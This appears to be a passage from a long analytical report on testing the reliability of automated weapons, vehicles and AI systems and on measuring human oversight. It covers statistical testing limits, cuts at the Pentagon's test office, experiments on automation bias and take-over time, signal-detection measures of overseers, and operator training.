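Some systems have to be far more reliable than 99%. Aviation authorities use a figure of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that could destroy an airliner. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines whether testing could establish such a rate for software. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

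Butler and Finelli argued that adding a backup program does not avoid the problem. Suppose two programs, written by separate teams, each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence at this level would take as much testing as before. Programmers working separately can make the same mistake, particularly on the hard parts of a task.

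The argument applies to human backups too, because the small, distant or damaged aircraft that confuse a ship's software may also confuse its crew. If the software misidentifies one aircraft in 1,000 and the crew misses half of those errors, one aircraft in 2,000 is in danger, rather than the one in 100,000 expected if the crew missed only one error in 100.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a tester should believe after a clean record. If the tester starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

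*t ÷ (t + s)*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving the next million. To be confident of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the tester would have to be nearly convinced of the system's reliability before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practices or past projects could supply enough evidence for that conviction.

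Driving needs less extreme reliability, but demonstrating it through road testing would still take many years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

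A large taxi company can drive such distances much faster. With 3,000 cars that each cover 250 miles a day, it would reach 275 million miles in about a year. But the cars would already be on public roads, so the miles would be a record of use rather than a test before approval. The company would probably also have updated the software during the year.

### Hard scenarios and prior evidence

All of these calculations assume that failures happen at their natural rate, but testers can also cause them deliberately. Suppose maintenance records show that the gun's display mislabels a friendly aircraft about once in 10,000 hours. Testers could watch crews for years without seeing this, so they cause it in every trial, which may take ten minutes. If 59 independent crews all stop the gun in time, testers can be 95% confident that crews fail on at most 5% of such occasions. Multiplying the two rates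 gives at most one unstopped attack in 200,000 hours.

This is the best reason to test people with deliberately hard scenarios, and it works because people fail often enough to measure. It does not solve Butler and Finelli's problem of independence. If jamming causes the mislabelling and also fills the crew's screen with false tracks, the trials have to include both. Crews in a trial may also be watching for a fault they would not expect on an ordinary night at sea. And the method covers only faults that somebody has thought of and whose frequency can be estimated, so the sum omits the risk from unknown faults.

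Testers can also reduce the number of new trials by counting earlier ones. Suppose crews completed 40 clean trials with the previous version of the gun's display. If the testers count each old trial as half a new one, they have the equivalent of 20 and need 39 more to reach 59. If they count each as a tenth, they need 55. The Department of Defense wants testers to make the fullest use of relevant data, including the contractor's own tests. This is reasonable for assessing the gun's mechanical reliability. But if the contractor's engineers operated the gun in those tests, the results add almost nothing to the evidence about ordinary sailors. Testers should publish the weight they choose, or at least record it, so that a critic can repeat the calculation with a different one.

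### Simulation and how to validate it

Simulation lets testers stage attacks that would be too dangerous, expensive or secret for a real range. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, used it for the F-35 fighter. According to the *Director's Introduction* to the office's January 2025 annual report, the Joint Simulation Environment allowed realistic scenarios with dense enemy defences that could not be completed in open air. The office considered the simulator critical to an adequate test, and the results informed the decision to start full-rate production.

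A computer can put the software of a gun or an aircraft through a million simulated attacks, but it cannot do this with a crew, because a ten-minute trial takes real people ten minutes and simulated people behave only as their programmers assumed. Simulation therefore adds a lot of evidence about software but only a little about human control, although it does let crews face rare events safely.

The results also depend on whether the simulation is accurate. DOT&E describes a "critical need" to validate simulations with live data. Testers can run the same scenario live and in the simulator and compare the results, but a test range can stage only some scenarios, and testers need the simulator most for the rest. For example, a simulator might agree with 20 live flights against two to four enemy radars, and testers might then use it to simulate 30 radars. If the aircraft's receiver overloads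 at ten radars and the model omits this, the comparison with live flights will not reveal the error.

Testers can reduce this risk but not remove it. They can record the simulator's prediction before each live flight, so that nobody adjusts the model to fit the result. They can test the receiver separately in a laboratory with 30 artificial signals. They can also check whether the errors grow with the number of radars. If the predicted detection range is wrong by 2% with two radars, 4% with four and 8% with eight, the model is a poor guide to what happens with 30, even though each error is small.

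When people take part in a simulation, their surroundings need checking as well. The NRC requires a control-room simulator to reproduce the layout, lighting, noise and temperature of the real room, and to deliver information with the same delays. The simulator must also include displays that the scenario does not use, because neighbouring displays affect how operators find the one they need. The company has to check all this before the trials start and document the trials' limitations afterwards. Even an exact copy of the room can't reproduce a crew's fear in a real emergency, or the months of uneventful shifts before it. The FDA asks medical device makers to test under conditions of actual use where a simulation is inadequate.

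DOT&E concluded that dedicated operational tests alone are not adequate for systems as complex as modern software and AI. It wanted testers to be involved from the start of a programme and to keep collecting data after the weapon enters service, from exercises and even operations. This is a sound response to the limits of a single test, but it requires more work from testers and the people who oversee them.

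### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The military services run most tests themselves, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because the services had an interest in seeing their own weapons pass. The scandals that led to its creation included failed tests of the Sergeant York, an Army air-defence gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

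On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by saying that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and reduce bureaucracy, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

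Counts of the civilian staff before the cut differ. Breaking Defense gives 126 positions, of which 106 were filled, while Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. Both put the number at 30 after the cut, and Defense One also counts 15 service members. The office has since recovered slightly, to 45 authorised civilian positions in January 2026, according to a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO.

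The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some of the drop came from the Pentagon cancelling or merging programmes rather than from the staff cuts. Even with fewer programmes to oversee, the number per authorised civilian position rose from about two to nearly four.

Congress gave the testing office $336 million for 2026, only slightly less than the $349 million of 2025. Some reports of the budget cut are therefore misleading, including the letter from Warren's office, which describes a reduction of almost 80%. The large cut is in the 2027 request, which is two-thirds lower than the 2026 budget, at $112 million, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War). A law passed after the reorganisation requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its duties,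 so members of Congress have a legal argument against the 2027 figure as well as a practical one.

The argument for the cuts is that slow testing also harms troops, who go without a useful weapon while they wait. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. Those who spoke to Defense One thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

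But GAO also found that it reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The officials who assess individual weapons reported having more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields, and warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Officials also worried that the military services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for prototypes. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route.

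These warnings come from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and they do not show that any weapon has entered service with an untested crew. But the mechanism they describe is plausible. When a service reports 60 successful trials, an overseer needs time and knowledge of the field to ask how many crews took part and who chose them. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had not produced an analysis to justify the reorganisation, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, so outsiders cannot check whether the functions removed were redundant.

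They can no longer easily check the test results either. By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including those available for years, though readers with a Defense Department access card can still open them. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is serious for details such as a crew's reaction time, but it is a weaker reason for withholding whole reports that the office had written for public release, many of which an adversary could have copied long ago.

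## Experiments on whether people notice and correct errors

A navy can use an operational test to measure how often its crews miss a fault, but a test with six or twelve crews will rarely show why. Psychologists have looked for the reasons since the early 1990s, using simpler tasks and more participants. They have identified conditions in which people stop noticing errors, and an operational test that leaves out those conditions will make a crew look better than it is. Their results can't predict how often the crew of a particular gun will fail.

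### Errors the automation fails to report

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

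After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. It occurred when participants had other tasks to do, but when they only had to monitor, they detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. A test like the ten-minute gun trials described earlier could therefore end before complacency sets in, and a test in which the operator has no other work could fail to produce it at all.

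Monitoring is tedious even without automation, so the participants might have missed the same malfunctions with no automated routine to rely on. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that tested this with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight short flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response, and half had no aid.

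The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The events were evidently easy to see, and the most likely explanation is that students with the aid had come to wait for its prompts. The experimenters had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

### Following wrong advice

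The aid also made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and 23% followed all six. Researchers call following a contradicted recommendation an error of commission, and missing an unannounced event an error of omission. The term "automation bias" covers both. Students who believed that the aid was there to take over responsibility for the monitoring made more omission errors.

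Even so, the students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on the routine events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake, the aid does more harm than good. An average score therefore isn't enough to judge whether people and a machine work well together, because mistakes on the rare events where the machine fails may be the ones that cause deaths.

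In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of omission and commission as the individuals. The student acting as co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have been a distraction. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The pairs' results suggest that a second person at the same desk is not necessarily a second safeguard. They are weaker evidence against the AI Act's rule for face matches, which requires the two reviewers to work separately.

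These participants were students with little at stake, but the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Radiologists at all levels of experience also read mammograms less accurately when a computer gives them a wrong recommendation.

### Taking over

An operator who notices a failure may still be slow to deal with it. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In one experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. They probably understood it less well because they had been receiving information passively instead of working things out. Participants who kept more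 control over the task lost less of their awareness of the situation.

The choice of which steps to automate affects how well people recover when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people shared a control task with a computer. The computer was given different steps of the task, such as monitoring, choosing an option and carrying it out. People recovered less well from a computer failure when the computer had been carrying out the chosen actions. This may be inconvenient for designers, since carrying out actions is often the easiest step to automate.

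Researchers have collected much more data on drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. It used 520 average take-over times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, which makes the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives drivers look generous, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

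Part of that range reflects drivers' choices, since the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to rush. Other differences matter more for safety. Holding a phone or another device added 1.3 seconds on average, and drivers took over 1.4 seconds sooner when an alarm sounded or vibrated than when they could only see it. They were also a second faster the second time they took over. A driver whose car has driven itself without trouble for months is more like a participant in the first trial, so an average over repeated trials is too optimistic. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

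Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, also pointed out in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the group averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average times also had a wider spread of times, with a correlation of 0.82.

A rough calculation shows that the share of very slow drivers can rise sharply when the mean time rises by less than a second. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher, because a few slow drivers pull it up. The calculation assumes that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times, with the same ratio of mean to median. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 1.6 drivers in 1,000 would take longer than ten seconds. Groups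 holding a device had a mean of 3.61 seconds, which is a third higher, and about 9 in 1,000 of these drivers would take longer than ten seconds, which is almost six times the share. An assessor should therefore ask for the slowest 1% of times, and for enough drivers to estimate them.

Speed is also a poor measure of how well drivers take over. Liang (2025) notes that drivers with more time tend to take over more slowly but better. A carmaker that shortened the warning could therefore report faster take-overs even though drivers were performing worse.

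### Deciding with advice from AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working without it, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. It would have been reasonable to expect a recruiter or a doctor working with AI to do better than either alone, because they usually have more time than a driver and may know more about the case than the software does.

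Combining people with an AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse, presumably because people overrode good advice and accepted bad advice. The second finding matters more for oversight, since organisations often adopt an AI system because it outperforms their staff. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work, and most oversight consists of making decisions.

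The meta-analysis does not show that oversight always fails, because outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues treat it as the highest of three. The lowest requires that the person can take over when the system reaches its limits, and the middle one requires that the person can identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A doctor who slightly lowers a diagnostic program's average accuracy but prevents its few fatal mistakes would be overseeing it effectively by this measure.

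AI advice can both prevent and cause medical errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, but these made up less than 2% of all diagnoses, much less than the 9-percentage-point drop in the overall error rate. A hospital could reduce errors further by finding the scans on which the AI misleads people, and the researchers adjusted the model to give it fewer opportunities to do so.

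BrainFacts also reports research on hiring tools. Showing recruiters ratings on several factors helped them more than showing a single overall score, but reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. This raises doubts about laws and company policies that rely on making a named person responsible.

### Checking language models and agents

Overseeing a language model that writes or grades text takes time because the overseer has to read the text. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers graded by OpenAI's o4-mini model. Some used what they had learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. Others concentrated on borderline answers, or on answers that were easy to grade. The workshops were meant to find out what overseers need rather than to measure how many errors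 they catch.

An overseer in that position could instead spend a minute on each of 20 answers chosen at random. If eight of the 82 grades were wrong, this sample would have a 90% chance of containing at least one of them. On average it would contain only about two, so about six students would keep a wrong grade. Sampling is therefore much better for finding out that a model makes mistakes than for correcting them. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A company that promises to correct each mistake needs real-time oversight, but a sampling programme is evidence only of systemic oversight.

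AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps using other software, pose a further difficulty for reviewers because errors can occur in steps before the output they see. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at drug and technology companies and a university, gives the example of an agent that ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. One component correctly extracts the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past recruitment figures. But the information passed between components omits the hospitals' current capacity, so the final ranking is plausible but misleading. A reviewer who sees only the ranking may see no sign of the error.

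Burugupalli and colleagues want companies to test an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. They treat human review as a control that itself needs validation, and rate an agent's risk before giving any credit for review. This is sensible, because a manager might otherwise label an agent low-risk just because somebody approves its work. Their framework is a way to plan what evidence to collect, and they say it still needs testing to see whether different assessors and organisations get consistent results with it.

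It is unclear how much an agent's full record helps reviewers, since a record of 300 steps contains more signs of error than the final answer but takes longer to read. An experimenter could give half the reviewers only the final answer and the other half the record as well, allow every reviewer the same amount of time, and compare how many planted errors each group corrects.

### Measuring an overseer

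Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. An overseer catches and corrects 60% of the wrong ones, but also overrides 4% of the correct ones and replaces them with something wrong. The number of errors that remain is

*50 × 0.40 + 950 × 0.04 = 20 + 38 = 58*

Oversight has increased the number of errors from 50 to 58, even though the overseer catches most of the system's mistakes and rarely overrides a correct output, because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. At these rates of catching mistakes and overriding correct outputs, the overseer reduces errors only if more than 6.25% of the system's outputs are wrong. If 10% were wrong, errors would fall from 100 to 76. If 1% were wrong, they would rise from 10 to about 44. An overseer who reduced errors in an early version of a system can therefore increase them as the system improves, even if the overseer's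 two rates stay the same.

Organisations can easily take the override rate from their logs, but it would not reveal this. The overseer in the example overrides 68 outputs in 1,000, or 6.8%. Someone who picked 68 outputs at random would have the same rate but catch only about 3 of the 50 errors and wrongly override about 65 correct outputs, leaving about 112 wrong. Someone who caught 49 of the errors and wrongly overrode 19 correct outputs would also have the same rate, but leave 20 wrong. A low override rate can mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking its outputs.

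Researchers separate an overseer's ability to detect errors from their readiness to override. In signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues recommend for describing oversight, each output gives the overseer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer overrides when the impression exceeds some threshold. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages is

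*d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs overridden)*

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the overseer in the example, this gives 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0. The value of *d′* measures the ability to detect errors. An overseer can change the threshold without becoming any better or worse at telling right from wrong.

The table shows this overseer's results at three thresholds, all with a *d′* of 2.0. In the last two columns, each missed error counts as much as 5 or 20 wrongly overridden outputs.

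| Overseer | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts 5 times | Cost if a miss counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Reluctant to override | 31 | 10 | 41 | 165 | 630 |
| As in the example | 20 | 38 | 58 | 138 | 438 |
| Quick to override | 8 | 152 | 160 | 192 | 312 |

If all errors matter equally, the overseer should override less often, which would reduce errors to 41. If a missed error is five times as bad as a wrong override, the original threshold is the best of the three. If it is 20 times as bad, the overseer should override far more often, even though this would spoil 152 outputs. That last case might describe a program that screens scans for cancer, where a false alarm leads to another test and a miss may lead to a death. The assessor therefore has to set the relative weights of the two errors before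 the test, as with any pass mark.

Managers can also use the two measures separately to decide what to change. An overseer with a low *d′* needs better information, more time or a different job. One with a high *d′* and the wrong threshold may need only clearer instructions, or a rule against penalizing people who stop the system. A test should also record whether each correction was right. If the overseer in the example noticed 30 errors but replaced 10 of them with different errors, the total would rise from 58 to 68.

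### From checklists to experiments

A regulator could ask organisations for these figures or accept something much cheaper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of options from checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers counted how many errors they noticed and checked whether they overrode the right outputs. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the system's decisions.

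Each approach has serious weaknesses. A checklist can grow without limit, because it could cover anything from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift. An organisation can also meet every item while its staff approve everything. An experiment requires specialists and takes time, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Nobody has decided how often to repeat an experiment, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. According to the paper, an organisation can justify any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible if there are no concrete standards.

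An experiment may need many outputs to show whether overseers help. Say a company plants 30 wrong outputs among 200 correct ones, and its overseers catch 18 of the wrong ones and override 8 of the correct ones. These are the same rates as before, 60% and 4%, but the 95% confidence ranges are 41% to 77% for catching errors and 1.7% to 7.7% for overriding correct outputs. Applied to 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the favourable ends of both ranges would leave about 28 errors and the unfavourable ends about 103, counting wrongly overridden outputs as errors. So after reviewing 230 outputs, the company still doesn't know whether its overseers help. Planting errors has also made them more than twice as common as in normal work, which may encourage people to override more than usual.

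The paper suggests combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it might trigger experiments in the wrong places. A company with good paperwork and inattentive staff would get a clear but wrong result from the checklist, so no experiment would follow. It would make more sense to require experiments where undetected errors would do the most harm, and to use checklists to reject arrangements that can't work, such as one without a functioning stop button.

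Some errors are hard to score because definitions of fairness conflict, so one researcher might count a hiring decision as an error that another would accept. Discrimination may also show up only across many decisions. A recruiter who looks at one rejected applicant cannot see that the program rejects women twice as often as men with the same qualifications. To test whether an organisation would catch this, researchers have to give somebody the results for hundreds of applicants.

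Gaube and colleagues assign such patterns to systemic oversight in a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They add a layer of compliance oversight, in which officers enforce laws and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual scan results, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns of false alarms and missed bleeds, and a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions. They provide a template for organisations to record who monitors what in each layer, how often, by what rule they decide and what they can do about it.

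Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. This is useful to learn from a workshop, and it fits with Skitka's finding that pairs did no better than individuals. A completed template only describes what should happen, but an assessor could use it to decide which people to test and which errors to plant.

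### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that these policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. The second is that the policies appear to provide a safeguard, which gives governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms without addressing the flaws. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can then blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

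A hypothetical case illustrates the second objection. Suppose the staff of a benefits office make 40 errors in 1,000 decisions. The office would reject a program that makes 50 if no one reviewed its decisions. But a rule requires human oversight, and the office expects reviewers to catch most of the 50 errors, so it buys the program. The reviewers perform like the overseer in the earlier example, and the office ends up with 58 errors. The rule has led to more errors, because without it the office would have kept its old procedure.

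Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the individual reviewer.

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the failures come from asking people to do the wrong job, and that the same overseer does better with a better selection of cases. Suppose the system marks 200 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. If the overseer reviews only those 200, still correcting 60% of errors and spoiling 4% of correct outputs, they correct about 24 errors and introduce about 6. The total falls from 50 to about 32. The overseer also has five times as long for each case, which might improve both rates. Better displays and more manageable workloads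 could help further.

This works only if the system is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In the example, nobody checks the other ten errors, and there would be more of them if a change in the system's surroundings made it confidently wrong. An organisation would also need to check a random sample of the unmarked outputs. Selecting outputs for review also does not help if the system serves a bad purpose. More accurate fraud scores do not address the objection that an office should not be scoring families for fraud at all.

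In practice, Green and these defenders both need an experiment with the actual overseers and the actual selection of cases before the system goes into use. Green would have the agency wait for the results, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act lets a provider sell a system designed for effective oversight before anyone has measured the oversight at the office that buys it. Green has the better case where a wrong decision is hard to reverse, because people in these experiments often missed obvious errors.

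## Studies of operator training and skill loss

When operators miss errors, the usual remedy is to train them. Training takes less time than redesigning a system, and weapons rules, aviation rules and the EU AI Act all call for it in some form. It can give operators knowledge of what the system cannot do, practised responses to particular events, trust that matches the system's reliability, and enough manual skill to do the job without the system. An operator can have one of these without the others. For example, a pilot may know when the autopilot will disconnect but still fly badly by hand.

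### Assessing what operators have learned

| What training can supply | How to assess it | A result that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Show operators new cases and ask which ones the system will get wrong | A quiz on the limits listed in the manual |
| Practised responses | Stage the event without notice, and record how fast and how correctly operators respond | A drill that everyone knew was coming |
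| Calibrated trust | Compare how closely operators check the system where it is reliable and where it is not | A questionnaire on whether they trust it |
| Manual skill | Switch the automation off some months after the course | A flying test on the last day of the course |

A course certificate records, at best, that a trainee passed on one day, on tasks the trainee expected. In a simulator experiment with 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, seven said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. When researchers then made instruments fail, these seven coped no better than the other nine. The researchers suspected that the refresher courses covered only a few familiar failures.

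A short check gives weak evidence about one operator, even if it is well designed. An operator who mishandles three surprises in ten has a 70% chance of passing a check with one surprise, and a 34% chance of passing one with three. An employer can use short checks to estimate reasonably well how a group of operators performs, but needs many more trials to identify the unsafe ones.

### Meeting failures in training

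Trainers can warn people that an automated aid makes mistakes, or let them experience some. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels and gas flows, but they had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds.

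All the students heard that the aid could fail. During an hour of practice with ten faults, half the students also experienced two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
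| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

The effect is large, but the groups were tiny. The 18% is two people out of 11, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The advantage lasted for only one failure, because the students who had only been warned became careful once the aid had failed. Still, the first failure is the one that matters in a real plant, and it is better for an operator to experience it in a simulator.

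The training did not help when the aid's diagnosis was wrong. About 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair that the aid recommended for the last fault, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of these students hadn't checked enough readings to prove the aid wrong, but about a fifth had looked at every reading they needed.

In an earlier experiment with the same task, also with 24 people, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during practice. This reduced their complacency but did not remove it. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard a warning, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

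Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the automation performs. They also point out that the students reasonably distrusted only the alarms, because during training the alarms had failed and the diagnoses had always been right. However, operators calibrate their trust to the failures their trainers chose, and the real system may fail in other ways.

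*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two spacecraft experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Employers can expect such training to reduce errors somewhat, but they can't rely on it where almost no errors are acceptable.

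These participants supervised a process for a couple of hours. There seems to be little comparable evidence yet on training people to oversee modern AI. A reviewer might use an AI assistant that summarises a benefit claim, checks it against the rules and recommends a decision. If the training course contained errors only in the summaries, the reviewer might learn to reread the summaries but still accept the recommendations. To test this, researchers could train one group of reviewers with planted errors and only warn another group about errors, then test both on new kinds of error after a week and after six months. They would also need to count how many correct outputs each group overrode.

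### Surprise and startle

Operators surprised by an event must first work out what is happening, which they don't have to do in a drill announced in advance. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots regularly practise: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but when the same events came unexpectedly, they took longer to respond and made more mistakes in the procedures. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* also describes this result. An examiner who saw only the familiar versions would have overestimated how well the pilots could handle unexpected emergencies.

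Psychologists distinguish surprise, which follows when events contradict what a person expected, from startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. A slowly drifting instrument can surprise a pilot without startling them. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that in simulated flights, pilots who were more strongly startled also processed information more slowly. But the most startling scenarios didn't slow processing the most, probably because workload and the difficulty of the flying affected it more than startle did.

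A Dutch experiment tested whether pilots can practise for surprises. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. For the other ten, who knew only that something would go wrong, the researchers varied the type of failure, its timing and the wind.

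Both groups then flew a circuit at a new airport. One engine gradually lost power, the rudder lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to land. They had not practised this combination. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable training did. Of the other eight, four lost control in the air and four came down off the runway. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls, which made the problem worse.

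During practice, the group with varied training took longer to identify failures, so an instructor who compared the courses by how well pilots did in practice would have picked the wrong one.

The benefit did not appear in another test, in which the airspeed indicator gradually gave false readings, a fault neither group had practised. Both groups took about two minutes to identify the problem, with no significant difference between them, so the varied course had apparently taught pilots about uneven engine power rather than how to handle surprises in general. Varied training also did not help pilots recognise the engine failure sooner. Those who identified it took an average of 22 seconds after varied training and 20.5 seconds after predictable training, though some of that delay was unavoidable because the engine took 20 seconds to lose its power. The pilots were tested straight after practising,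 so it is not known how much they would have remembered a year later.

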